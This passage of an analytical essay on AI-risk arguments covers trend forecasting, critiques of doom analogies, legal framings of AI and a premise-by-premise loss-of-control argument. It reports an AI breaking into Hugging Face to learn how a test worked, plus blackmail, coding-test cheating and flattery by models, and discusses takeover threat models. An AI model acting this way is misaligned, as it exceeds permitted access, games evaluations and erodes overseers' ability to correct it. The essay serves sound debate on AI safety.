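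The reply is right that every forecast assumes some likeness between the future and the past. But a numerical trend can be checked against a measurement on a known date. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, at about six hours, and horizons were then doubling roughly every 135 days. Extending that trend by five months gave a prediction of about 13 hours for May 2026, and the measured figure was about 12. A figure of 7 or 40 would have counted against the trend, but no measurement that month could have counted against the chimpanzee comparison in the same way. Barnett's own picture is also hard to test this way, because "shared concepts" and "growing oversight" have no agreed units.

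Barnett took the complaint further with two co-founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares fill their book with parables instead of premises that evidence could refute. The book's online appendix does cite behaviours such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and antisemitism as evidence that AI has alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are recognisably human.

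They also say that nobody could disprove a theory on which friendly behaviour is a mask. If a colleague brings cookies to the office, it might be generosity or a plot to poison everyone, but we don't take the plot seriously without specific evidence. The fifth check applies to this analogy. We trust the colleague partly because we know thousands of people who have shared food and almost none who have poisoned it. Developers also select models by how they behave during training, whereas we don't normally pick colleagues by rewarding the ones who look most generous while we watch. That is a reason to want evidence beyond good behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour is false.

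Barnett and colleagues' comparison of AI to Microsoft is harder to answer. They use it against the claim that engineers will get only one try at superintelligence. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but it also can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a wide range of similar levels of power, in which people can see problems and fix them. Microsoft is safer in that range than an AI would be, because it depends on employees who have to obey the law. Still, the range exists whether a company or an AI is in it, which supports Collier's objection to the idea that there will be only one try.

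The attack on Hugging Face fits the views of Barnett and colleagues about as well as those of their opponents. Barnett and colleagues listed reward hacking among the most plausible risks because existing systems already did it. In reward hacking, a system finds an unintended way to get a high score, and an AI that breaks into a company to learn how a test works is a serious case. But they described reward hacking as something developers could patch, and they did not predict anything on this scale.

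### What the comparison does in law

People in government can't always wait for a better model of AI, and the comparison they start with often determines which rules apply. Matthijs Maas's survey of 55 comparisons, for the Institute for Law & AI, gives several examples. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison leads to a different view of whether the weapons are legal. In the United States, a 1996 law might protect a chatbot's maker from liability for its false statements if the chatbot counts as a kind of search engine, but might not if it counts as producing its own content.

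Rejecting a comparison can also hold back a field. In the 1950s, Soviet philosophers dismissed the likeness between minds and machines as bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet researchers came to treat computers as tools to think with and focused on managing large systems, while American agencies funded attempts to build thinking machines.

The choice between comparing AI to a mind and to a machine is now political. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed calling AI "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects that such terms distort how people understand the technology and misdirect public concern and law. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic policies against superintelligence would make matters worse. They favour resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harms nobody predicted.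 According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, their view implies that laws against the dangers of human-level AI would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets.

That argument also applies in reverse, because waiting could be the more harmful mistake if AI turns out not to be a normal technology. Both sides therefore need to say how likely they think each case is and how much harm each mistake would do, and they can't get either estimate from a comparison.

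### Losing control, without the chimpanzees

The sixth check is to state the claim without the analogy. The embryo and car arguments both reduce to the modest claim that early versions are weak evidence about later ones. The chimpanzee argument for loss of control takes more rewriting, because "more intelligent" stood for several separate claims.

1. Companies will let AI agents pursue goals for long periods with little supervision.
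2. Some of those agents will pursue aims that their operators did not intend, and the operators will not be able to prevent it reliably.
3. Those agents will become better than organised people, who have AI tools of their own, at the work that decides who keeps control.
4. They will get enough access to money, computers and physical systems to use that advantage.
5. People will not notice and correct the problem while they still can.

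Conclusion: people will permanently lose the power to stop or redirect the agents.

| Premise | Evidence in late 2026 | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Little supervision | Agents already do software tasks that take a person a working day | Companies go back to approving each step |
| 2. Unintended aims | The attack on Hugging Face | Years of heavy use and hostile testing without a similar case |
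| 3. Decisive advantage | Strong at mathematics and hacking, about level with expert forecasters, uneven at open-ended research | Teams of people with AI tools keep beating AI alone |
| 4. Enough access | Limited, since people still run the power stations and chip factories | Laws or habits that keep those systems in human hands |
| 5. No correction in time | Mixed, since the attack succeeded but people found out and investigated | Developers catch such failures early in one generation of models after another |

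The original argument got its third premise from the ape comparison, and the rewritten one needs another source for it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses hardware speed, as Bostrom did. Even if a computer needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neuron firing, it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The page does not present this as a prediction, and the figure is only as reliable as the guess of a thousand operations. Fast thinking also helps most with tasks where thinking takes most of the time, so it would help much more in breaking into a network than in building a factory.

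The ape version left out the fifth premise. Gorillas could not have noticed that humans were becoming dangerous and organized a response. People can do this with AI, so Barnett and colleagues' strongest objection is to this premise. A fast takeoff would weaken that objection more than their others.

Separate premises also make disagreements easier to locate. Suppose one person gives each of five premises a 40% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and another person gives each 87%. Multiplying these gives the first person a 1% chance that the whole argument is right, and the second person 50%. They are as far apart as the pair in *But AI is Different*, but neither needs to hold a belief that evidence can't change. Multiplying can mislead, though, because anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into more and more steps. The result also covers only one way that people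 might lose control. They might also hand it over willingly because the agents do the work better.

Of the five premises, the second is the easiest to test soon. Developers can count how often agents do something serious that nobody intended, and outside investigators can check the count if the companies give them access. OpenAI voluntarily decided to open its records on the Hugging Face attack.
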